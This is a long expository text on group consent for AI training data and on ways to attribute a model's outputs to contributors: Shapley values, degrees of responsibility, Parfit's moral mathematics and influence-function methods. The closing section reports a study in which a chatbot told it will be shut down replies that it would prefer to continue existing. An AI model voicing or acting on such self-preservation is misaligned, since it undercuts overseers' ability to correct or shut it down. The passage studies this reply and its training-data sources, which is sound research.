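People subject to a consent assembly's decision haven't given their own consent. Kyi and colleagues compare the arrangement to democracy, in which citizens elect representatives to make decisions on their behalf. But the public doesn't elect a consent assembly, and even elected representatives make rules, which is different from giving consent. If a parliament allows companies to train on public photographs, it decides that they don't need permission from people who object. A consent assembly that agrees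 to training does the same, though its members are chosen by lot. That may be a good way to make such rules, and a well-informed panel could easily do better than a hurried legislature. Because the assembly is making rules, its decisions should have the safeguards that laws have, such as courts that can protect a minority's rights.

A group's refusal to share data is easier to defend than its agreement. If most of a choir agrees to let a model train on its recording, the objectors' voices are used against their will, whereas a refusal denies the willing singers an opportunity. That loss can be serious, for instance when speakers of a small language badly need a speech recogniser or a session musician needs the fee. But people who wanted to take part can usually offer their own recordings to somebody else, while objectors can't remove theirs from a trained model.

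Each person could also decide whether her own data goes into the model, while the group decides how the finished model may be used. If one of the fifty speakers says no, her recordings are left out. The other forty-nine vote on whether the voice may appear in election advertisements, having known about that vote before they joined. This arrangement works only if the group can separate its members' data and control the finished model. It would not work for a choir recording, because the singers' voices can't be separated, or for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the group can't control how it is used.

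### Who belongs when the training set is the web

A Māori soprano might sing in a London choir and act in American television series. Her iwi, her choir, SAG-AFTRA and a British consent assembly could then each claim a say over recordings of her voice. If a developer needed all of them to agree, any one could block the others, but if it needed only one, it could pick the group most willing to agree.

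For a training set like CommonPool, with pictures from all over the world, there isn't even a list of candidates to speak for the contributors. They include children, people who have died and people who appear only in the background of someone else's photograph. A national assembly can't speak for contributors in other countries, whose pictures are in the same files. A professional body speaks only for its members, who usually made a small part of the dataset.

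One can also define the group as the people the outputs will affect, rather than the people whose data went in. An assembly can do this more easily than a union, and the scenario by Kyi and colleagues does it by including people who never uploaded a picture. This definition would also include the Shetlanders who never wrote a story and the actors who will compete with Norwood. These people have a good claim to help decide how companies use a model, but no claim to give away somebody else's photographs.

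The choirs and Te Hiku could set terms because they held recordings that developers couldn't easily get elsewhere. SAG-AFTRA could because studios still need its members' work. People whose pictures are already in thousands of copies of a web dataset have neither advantage. Fortune (2026) quotes Crabtree-Ireland calling collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI, but even if these people organise, developers who already have their data have little reason to bargain with them. The group would need a law that obliges developers to negotiate.

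### What a group can find out for its members

Serpentine should be able to tell a singer reliably whether it has her voice, because it knows which choirs it recorded. Te Hiku can tell its speakers which companies it has allowed to use their recordings. An actor may learn from her union that a studio has licensed her series for AI training, but the duty to notify doesn't cover films that a studio uses itself, passes to an affiliated company or gives away for free. The union may also have to keep what it learns in the follow-up meeting confidential. A consent assembly would know which uses it had approved, but not whose pictures were in the files.

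A group has two advantages over an individual in finding out how much its data mattered to a model. Its data is more likely to have a measurable effect, and it can make a test part of the deal. The choirs could have asked the developers to retrain the model 15 times, leaving out a different choir each time. Testing each singer separately would have taken several hundred training runs. A large developer would refuse to run the choir test on its biggest models, but it might agree to run it on a small version.

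Votes and contracts can't establish how the data shaped a particular output. If the model generates a new hymn, Serpentine can list the 15 choirs that helped to train it, but it can't tell from the list whether the Belfast choir or the Leeds choir had more influence on the tenor part. That requires measurement, and measuring each choir's influence still wouldn't show how much an individual singer contributed.

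## What it means to have contributed to an output

With unlimited computing power, the engineers behind the choir model could retrain it on every combination of the 15 choirs and listen to the hymn that each version sang. They still couldn't say how much the Belfast choir had contributed to the tenor part without first deciding what "how much" means. There are several definitions, and they give different answers even for training sets of three or four photographs.

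### Four definitions

Let $N$ be the set of all contributors. For any group $S$ of them, let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained only on that group's data would produce the output from the same request and the same noise, and 0 otherwise. The model trained on everyone's data produced the output, so $v(N) = 1$.

The leave-one-out effect is the difference between what the model does and what it would have done without contributor $i$'s data:

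$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, also takes smaller training sets into account. Imagine that the contributors join the training set one at a time, in random order, and that somebody retrains the model after each arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average rise in $v$ when she joins, over all $n!$ orders in which $n$ contributors could arrive:

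$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B) \,\big]$$

where $B$ is the group that joined before her. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters was decisive. If he wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody helped to elect him. Their degree of responsibility is

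$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person decisive. At 6–5, $k$ is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. With training data, a change means leaving out another contributor. If no such changes could make someone decisive, her degree is 0.

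Resemblance can be measured without retraining the model, by converting the output and a contributor's work into lists of numbers and computing how similar the lists are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts this way, using the model's own internal lists, and labels the result "Similarity not causation". The label is right because the calculation doesn't include $v$. A photograph can score highly without having been in the training set, as happened when a program matched synthetic faces to celebrities whose pictures hadn't been used to make them. The network can also learn how light falls across a cheek from a photograph that looks nothing like the portrait it generates.

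### Three or four photographs

Suppose a training set contains three similar photographs, and a portrait appears if at least two of them are present. Removing any one photograph leaves the two that are needed, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the photographs could be added. The portrait first appears when the second photograph is added, and each photograph comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Removing one photograph makes both of the others decisive, so $k$ is 1 and each photograph's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

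Now suppose the portrait needs one distinctive photograph, D, together with any one of three interchangeable ones, A, B and C. Without D there is no portrait, so D has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and the others have 0. In a random order, D completes the portrait unless it is added first, which gives it a Shapley value of 3/4. A completes the portrait only if D is added first and A second, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. D's degree of responsibility is 1. A becomes decisive once B and C are removed, so its $k$ is 2 and its degree is 1/3.

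| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three: each photograph | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| D and one other: D | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| D and one other: A, B and C, each | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Resemblance has no column because it depends on what the pictures look like, which we can't tell from these descriptions. The three columns are all correct, and they summarise the same facts in different ways.

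The numbers also depend on who counts as one contributor. In the first example, suppose that two of the three photographs show the celebrity and the other shows a stranger. If we score photographs, her two have a combined Shapley value of 2/3, and leaving out either one changes nothing. If we score people, she gets 1 on all three definitions and the stranger gets 0, because her pictures are enough to produce the portrait and the stranger's alone is not. A developer that scores files could therefore tell her that neither of her photographs mattered, although the portrait couldn't be produced without them. The definitions allow either choice. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) let a data source be a single example or a whole set, and *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) can treat each artist in an image model's training data as one player.

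### A hundred thousand contributors

Take $n$ interchangeable contributors, any $m$ of whom suffice. The leave-one-out effect is 1 if $n = m$ and 0 if there is anyone to spare. The portrait appears when the $m$-th person joins, and everyone is equally likely to be that person, so the Shapley value is always $1/n$. Before one contributor becomes decisive, $n - m$ others have to leave, which makes the degree of responsibility $1/(n-m+1)$. With 100,000 contributors:

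| Number that suffices | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1/100,000 | 1/99,001 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 1/100,000 | 1/50,001 |
| 99,999 | 0 | 1/100,000 | 1/2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1/100,000 | 1 |

A Shapley value of 1/100,000 doesn't show whether the celebrity was indispensable or one of 99,000 spares. The leave-one-out effect does, but a single spare contributor reduces everybody's effect from 1 to 0. The degree of responsibility changes more gradually, but it also misses some differences. Chockler and Halpern point out that it is 1 both for the only voter in a 1–0 election and for each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

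For the CelebA faces, the number of photographs needed is probably between 1,000, where the networks still produced distorted copies, and 100,000, where the outputs of two networks agreed. A real portrait also changes gradually as photographs are removed, with no sharp threshold. Suppose $v$ measures closeness to the original portrait on a scale from 0 to 1, and grows with the square root of the share of photographs present. Leaving out one of 100,000 then lowers $v$ by about 1/200,000, while the Shapley value is still 1/100,000. The leave-one-out effects add up to only about half of the full score, because the network learns some of the same things from different photographs.

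Exact Shapley values also take far more computation. The leave-one-out test on the choirs takes 15 training runs. Computing the Shapley value requires a result for each of the 32,768 combinations of choirs. For 100,000 people, the number of combinations has more than 30,000 digits. In practice, researchers estimate both quantities, often without retraining.

### The rules behind the Shapley value

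The Shapley value owes its popularity to a theorem. It is the only way of distributing $v(N)$ that obeys four rules, or axioms, which *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains roughly as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
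- Linearity: shares in several outputs can simply be added up, so a contributor's share in a thousand portraits is the sum of her shares in each.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses the term "semivalues" for values that satisfy all of these axioms except efficiency, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) counts the leave-one-out effect among them. The leave-one-out effect fails only efficiency, because the contributors' shares need not add up to the value of the whole. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the plainest case in their teaching slides, *The Shapley Value*: if everybody is essential, each person's marginal contribution is the whole value, and it is impossible to pay everyone that much. For example, four indispensable contributors to a $100 portrait would be owed $400 in total.

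According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), critics of the axioms have argued that valuing data doesn't require efficiency and that linearity is mainly a technical convenience. The objection to linearity has limited force, because the Shapley value can be derived without that axiom. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both linearity and the null-player rule with a more intuitive condition: if a player comes to add at least as much to every group as before, her share must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

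Symmetry, which many researchers treat as basic to fairness, is easier to doubt. Suppose someone retouches a photograph and posts the copy, and either version would be enough for the model to produce the portrait. The two are interchangeable in training, so under symmetry each gets half the credit. Most people would give all of it to the original. One could do that by averaging only over the orders in which the original comes before the copy. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues for relaxing symmetry when valuing training data.

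Some people's work wasn't used but would have done just as well. In 1735 Leonhard Euler proved that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, using identities due to Newton. A much later proof uses Pythagoras's theorem instead. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask whether Pythagoras deserves some of the credit for the result, and prove that under the four axioms he can't have any. Credit can depend only on the route actually taken. By the same logic, someone who appears only in the second set of CelebA photographs gets no share in the first network's portrait, even though the second set would have produced nearly the same face.

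Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove that these axioms can encourage worse work. Suppose a creator can make an excellent work entirely from other people's material or a poor one entirely from her own. The axioms give her no credit for the first and full credit for the second, so if she cares about credit she will make the poor one. The problem disappears if we drop linearity and divide the credit equally among everybody who could have contributed to at least one version. They compare this to a list of citations, which names relevant earlier work without weighting it.

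### Parfit's miners

Philosophers found problems with dividing credit into shares long before generative models existed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere without help. On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, five people who save a hundred lives save twenty each. On this view, the fifth person should join the others, since twenty is more than ten. The ten people then die, even though four people were enough to save the miners.

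Next, suppose that only four rescuers are available, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. On the share view, staying would count as saving only twenty-five of the hundred miners, so she should leave, even though all hundred would then drown.

Parfit concludes that people deciding what to do should compare what would happen if they act with what would happen if they don't, which is the leave-one-out effect. By this measure, each of the four indispensable rescuers saves a hundred lives. Parfit accepts that this adds up to four hundred, since each rescuer saves the hundred with the others' help. In a smaller example from the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins by two judges to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for her each made the difference to that single victory.

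But the leave-one-out effect also leads to absurd results. If all five rescuers stand on the platform, no single rescuer makes a difference, so nobody seems to have saved the miners. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither seems to have harmed him. Parfit answers that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together help or harm people, even if it changes nothing by itself. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. This group includes both gunmen but nobody unconnected to the shooting.

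Parfit's groups are closely related to the degree of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that this degree is one divided by the size of the smallest responsible group a person belongs to. The gunmen form a group of two, so each has a degree of 1/2. If 50,000 of 100,000 contributors suffice for a portrait, it takes 50,001 of them to prevent it, and each has a degree of 1/50,001. Any 50,001 would do, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same difficulty with the five rescuers, and for such cases he turned to what people know or have reason to believe. Someone who believes that a group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it.

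Counting only the smallest group can mislead. Suppose a portrait appears if photograph 1 is in the training set, or if photographs 2 and 3 both are. Preventing it requires removing photograph 1 and one of the others, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though photograph 1 alone is enough to produce the portrait. The Shapley value is 2/3 for photograph 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. In the example with D, Parfit's definition, taken literally, makes D the whole group, even though D could have produced nothing without one of the other three.

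Another of Parfit's examples is closer to how a model blends its data. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which goes out to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each person gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, so if one pint had been missing, nobody would have gone thirsty or noticed the difference. Parfit argues that such small effects still count when they reach enough people. Similarly, the celebrity's photographs don't supply the jawline of one portrait. If they make up one part in 100,000 of every portrait and the model generates ten million, she has contributed the equivalent of a hundred portraits. This is a good reason to look at her effect on the model as a whole. But if her photographs make no difference at all to any portrait, she has contributed nothing, however many portraits the model generates.

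### Causing a portrait without making a difference

Ben Eggleston, a later critic, thinks Parfit's appeal to groups gives moral weight to mere participation, which is hard to reconcile with his attack on shares. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that there is a position in between. An act can be among the causes of a result without making a difference to whether it happens. For example, if a woman shoots and kills a man who would otherwise have died of poison a few minutes later, her shot is a cause of his death but makes no difference to whether he dies that evening.

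Similarly, the celebrity's photographs helped adjust the network during training, so they have a causal connection to the portrait even if the network would have produced it without them. A Shetlander who never published anything belongs to the group whose dialect a model imitates, but has no such connection to the model's stories.

Petersson also discusses the philosopher David Lewis's question of how much an event must change before it becomes a different event. If the tiniest change is enough, the poisoned man would have died a different death without the shot. Removing one photograph would probably also change some of the portrait's pixels imperceptibly. If that makes it a different portrait, every contributor has a leave-one-out effect of 1. But then the order in which the program shuffled the photographs also has an effect of 1, just as a breeze that nudged the bullet becomes a cause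 of the man's death. Anyone computing a leave-one-out effect therefore has to decide first how much an output must change to count as a different one.

### Payment, acknowledgement, explanation and blame

Dividing a fixed sum requires shares that add up to the whole. Leave-one-out effects would pay nobody for the portrait that needs any two of three photographs, because removing one still leaves enough to produce it. The Shapley value, or some other agreed division, therefore suits royalties better. How accurately the shares can be estimated also matters. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how training examples influence generated outputs, urges caution in using such estimates to pay contributors.

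Shares are a poor guide to decisions, for the reason Parfit gave. If the celebrity is deciding whether to withdraw her photographs, or a developer is deciding how much to offer her to stay, the decision should depend on how the model would change without her, or without her and everyone she could persuade to leave with her.

Acknowledgement is simpler, since a name is either on the list or not. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for such lists, called counterfactual credit attribution. A program produces an output and a list of the works it credits. For every work, the outputs that leave it uncredited must be statistically almost the same as those the program would have produced without access to that work. In the example with D, the program must always credit D. If two of three photographs suffice, an empty list passes the test.

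Lawyers use a more generous standard, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test to the definition of a cause that underlies the degree of responsibility. All three photographs pass, because each is necessary to a pair that suffices. If there were 100,000 interchangeable contributors and any half of them sufficed, the first standard would allow a list with no names, while the NESS test would require all 100,000.

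Crediting each word correctly doesn't guarantee correct credit for a whole text. Cohen and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* with a model that writes two letters and can consult one document. Without the document, it writes "ab" in, say, one per cent of cases and "ba" in the rest. With the document, it writes "ba" just as often but credits the document for the second letter. In the remaining one per cent of cases, it writes either "aa" and credits the document, or "ab" and doesn't. Each letter passes the test for correct credit when taken separately, but every uncredited text is now "ab", which the model would rarely have written without the document. The proof concerns documents that a model consults while writing, and Cohen and Zhang leave the crediting of training data for single outputs to future work.

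Someone who wants an explanation usually wants to know why the portrait has a particular feature, such as a scar on its chin. If D is the only photograph with a scar, D explains the scar, while A, B and C only help explain why the portrait looks like a face. Resemblance can help find a candidate like D, but only a test with D left out can confirm it. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility, so explanations based on this measure may seem natural.

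Blame depends on what people knew. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1, and the others' is 0. Each marksman's degree of blame, which is the responsibility he should have expected beforehand, is 1/10. A woman who posted holiday photographs in 2010 didn't expect an image generator to learn from them, so she bears no blame for a cruel portrait, whatever her responsibility for it. A developer can't plead ignorance so easily, because a court may consider what the developer should have known.

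### Whether a share is a fact

Once people agree on what counts as the same portrait, each value of $v$ is a fact. For example, a model trained on A and D either produces the portrait or doesn't. The leave-one-out effect, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value all follow directly from such facts, but calling the Shapley value a person's share of the portrait adds a decision about how to divide it. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. It averages over hypothetical training sets, with data added in hypothetical orders.

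The law sometimes divides liability quite differently from degree of responsibility, even when everyone agrees on who did what. If two children break a $100 bottle by hitting it with stones at the same moment, and either stone would have been enough, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern note that American courts may let the owner recover the full $100 from one child if the other has no money.

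Still, some divisions fit the facts better than others. It would be hard to justify paying someone whose data could never have affected the portrait. Equal shares are the obvious choice for interchangeable contributors, because nothing about their influence on the output favours one over another.

When contributors differ, the facts allow more than one way to divide the money. Suppose the portrait that needs D and one other photograph earns $1,200. The Shapley value gives D $900 and the others $100 each. A division in proportion to responsibility gives D $600 and the others $200 each, and one in proportion to leave-one-out effects gives D everything. All three pay out the full amount and treat A, B and C alike. The contributors would have to agree on one division, preferably before anyone knows whose photograph will be D.

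## How influence functions and other tracing methods work

Dividing the credit for a portrait requires knowing what the model would have done without particular photographs. Retraining it 100,000 times, leaving out one photograph each time, would show this but would be too expensive. An influence function estimates this leave-one-out effect from gradients, using the finished model and its training data. The idea dates from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

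### Giving one example slightly more weight

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

where $L(z_i, \theta)$ is the error on example $z_i$. To estimate what happens if one photograph $z$ leaves the training set, start with a much smaller change:

1. Give the photograph a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At $\epsilon = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $\epsilon = -1/n$ the photograph is gone.
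2. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$.
3. Change $\epsilon$ slightly. The parameters have to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the equation at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$, and therefore $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$. Here $H$, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives of $J$.
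4. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model produces a certain output. Its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters.
5. Follow that rate in a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The result is

$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

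which is the estimated leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

The loss gradient for the training example, $\nabla L(z, \theta)$, measures how sensitive the model's loss on the photograph is to each parameter. If the model already fits the photograph perfectly, the gradient is zero and so is the score.

The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how much the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters. The average error rises steeply in directions that many examples constrain, and gently in others, where a single example can move the parameters a long way. Suppose that two photographs each pull on the parameters with a strength of 1, one in a direction that affects the shape of cheeks, where the curvature is 100, and the other in a direction that affects scars, where it is 0.5. Before dividing by $n$, the parameters move by 1/100 for the cheek and by 2 for the scar, so the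 photograph with the rare feature moves them 200 times as far.

The gradient of the output, $\nabla f$, filters out parameter changes that don't affect this output. For example, a photograph that affects only how the model draws spectacles has no influence on a portrait without them.

Because $f$ can be almost anything, the same formula can estimate two things a contributor might want to know. If $f$ is the average error on a thousand new portraits, the score estimates how much her photograph mattered to the model as a whole. If $f$ is the probability of one portrait, the score estimates how her photograph shaped that portrait. But a score can't establish that the photograph was used, because it can also be computed for a picture that was never in the training set. In that case, it estimates what adding the picture would do.

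### An average of five numbers

For example, a model might fit one parameter, $\theta$, to the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. If the error on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the best value of $\theta$ is the average, 10. The gradient for the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 30 will change the average by −20/5, or −4. The actual change is −5, because the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5.

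The estimate falls short because it treats a curve as a straight line. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the number 30, the exact average is $(10 + 30\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, which has a slope of 20 at $\epsilon = 0$ and gets steeper as $\epsilon$ falls towards −1/5.

Now put the 30 into larger and larger collections whose average, including the 30, is always 10:

| Numbers in the collection | Actual change without the 30 | Estimated change |
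|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 50 | −0.408 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | −0.02002 | −0.02 |
| 100,000 | −0.000200002 | −0.0002 |

The estimate's error shrinks from 20 per cent to 0.001 per cent, but the effect being estimated also nearly disappears. So for a simple model, the formula is most accurate for contributors who each have little effect.

A person's score is the sum of the scores of all their works in the training set. If one person supplied both the 8 and the 30, the formula predicts a change of 0.4 − 4 = −3.6, while the real change is −6. Adding the scores ignores that each removal gives the remaining numbers more weight.

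The last part of the formula turns a change in the parameter into a change in the output. Suppose the model generates random numbers from a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 5, and has produced a 12. The formula predicts that the model would have been 27 per cent less likely to produce a 12 without the 30 in its data, but the exact figure is 59 per cent.

### Making the formula affordable

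The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. The CelebA network has 7.6 million parameters, so its Hessian has 58 trillion entries. A language model with eight billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is far too large to invert.

Computing a gradient for every training example is expensive too. It takes about as much work as going through the training set once, which often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Storing the gradients is also impractical, because each one takes up 32 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model.

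Older methods calculated $H^{-1} \nabla f$ for one output without writing down the Hessian. They corrected an estimate repeatedly, often over thousands of steps that each took at least as much computation as a gradient, and then multiplied the result by each training gradient. This is slow, and the process has to start again for each new output.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the Hessian itself. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces them with two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the error signals at its outputs vary together. Multiplying an entry from one table by an entry from the other approximates one entry in the layer's part of the Hessian. This would be accurate if the inputs and error signals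 were unrelated and the layers didn't interact, but neither is quite true.

EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping the directions it identifies but measuring the curvature along each one separately. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as the step-by-step method and far faster when they had several outputs to examine. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between words. That omission may not matter much. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention accounted for 25 per cent of the analysed parameters in a small model and 14.5 per cent of the influence.

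In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) adapted K-FAC to image generators. The probability of a particular picture is hard to calculate for these models, so researchers usually let $f$ be the error the network makes when it denoises that picture. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* argues that this error can change without the picture changing. Its method, TID, estimates how much the predictions the network makes while denoising the picture would shift.

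Other methods shorten the gradients. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) first replaces the trained network with logistic regression, a much simpler model with a good leave-one-out formula that dates from 1981. Its inputs are the original network's gradients. *TRAK* then reduces every gradient to a short list of numbers, each a random mixture of all the numbers in the gradient. Two gradients that point in similar directions will usually have similar short lists. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that switching to a simpler model does little harm to the rankings, but making the lists too short does a lot.

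For an eight-billion-parameter model and lists of about 4,000 numbers, the recipe for the random mixtures would fill 128 terabytes. LoGra, a method from Choe and colleagues, reduces this to about one gigabyte. A layer's gradient is built from its inputs and its error signals, so LoGra shortens those two separately and multiplies the short versions, without computing the full gradient. The developer can store the results for all the training data and search them whenever somebody asks about an output. In their test on a model of this size, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

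Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in TrackStar and were able to search everything their model had trained on, 365 million passages of web text. TrackStar does the following with each passage:

1. Compute the gradient for the whole passage.
2. Divide each number in it by the size that is typical for that parameter, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't drown out the rest.
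3. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Correct for curvature. This step also plays down whatever the test questions have in common, such as their wording.
5. Scale the list to a length of one.

The lists take up 87 terabytes, whereas the full gradients would need more than 11 million. The final step was essential because without it, long and irrelevant passages ranked highest. But it also removes the size of each passage's influence, so TrackStar's scores can rank passages but no longer estimate how much the output would change without a given passage.

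### The question that the formula answers

The derivation assumes that training has a single best solution and reaches it. Linear models can satisfy this, but neural networks have many solutions of about the same quality, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice for such reasons.

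Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, and then the formula is not valid. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. They also add a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the adjusted formula estimates. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters of the finished network. The formula approximates the parameters that minimise

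$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\, |\theta - \theta_s|^2$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the network's prediction for training example $i$ has moved from the finished network's prediction. In words, start from the finished network and make it slightly worse on one example, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts the conclusion strongly: the adjusted formula gives the exact influence, but on a different object.

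To compare this with real retraining, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and repeated the training with a different example missing each time. The table shows how well the formula's predictions correlated with the changes they measured, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the finished network | Bae and colleagues' modified problem |
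|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The formula was nearly useless for predicting the effect of retraining but very good at predicting the solution to the modified problem. Most of the discrepancy came from the choice of what to predict. A network retrained from scratch may settle on a different solution, and if the finished network is instead trained further without the example, much of the change comes from the extra training. The straight-line approximation and the shortcuts in handling the curvature contributed far less, although the straight-line approximation became much worse when many examples were removed at once.

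Bae and colleagues argue that the modified problem is often the more useful one, since someone looking for a mislabelled picture doesn't care about the side effects of longer training. Whether it is more useful to a contributor depends on her complaint. If she agreed to training and now wants to withdraw, a small adjustment to the finished model is close to what she is asking about. If she never gave permission, she wants to know what the model would be like if it had never been trained on her photographs, and the formula isn't good evidence about that.

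Gradient-based tracing can also miss people whose work influenced the model early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect that their model learned very common facts, such as that Munich is in Germany, so early that the passages about them had only weak gradients by the end. Something similar could happen to the photographs from which an image model first learns that faces have two eyes.

An engineer also has to choose the amount of damping, $\lambda$, and this choice affects the scores. In the example with the cheek and the scar, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 reduces the movement caused by the scar from 2 to 1, and the movement caused by the cheek from 0.01 to 0.00995. The contributor with the rare feature loses half her score, while the other contributor loses almost nothing.

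### What comes out on top

The best-known lists of influential texts come from a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes. In one test, a user tells a chatbot that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent, and the chatbot replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked texts included a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America and an article about a coalition crisis in Israel. These texts had little in common with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want the crew to leave. Another highly ranked text was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

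For other replies too, small models' lists mostly matched the reply in wording, while large models' lists matched it in theme, sometimes across languages. If this trend has continued in the much larger models of 2026, an author may well influence an output that shares no phrase with anything she wrote.

Influence was also widely spread. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would make the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely. Among the eight replies whose scores they plotted, no text reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, an increase of about 10 per cent in likelihood. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the reply. Some contributors clearly mattered more than others, but a list of the top ten would leave out most of the influence. They searched only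 around ten million texts, a fraction of the training data, so the lists probably missed some of the most influential ones.

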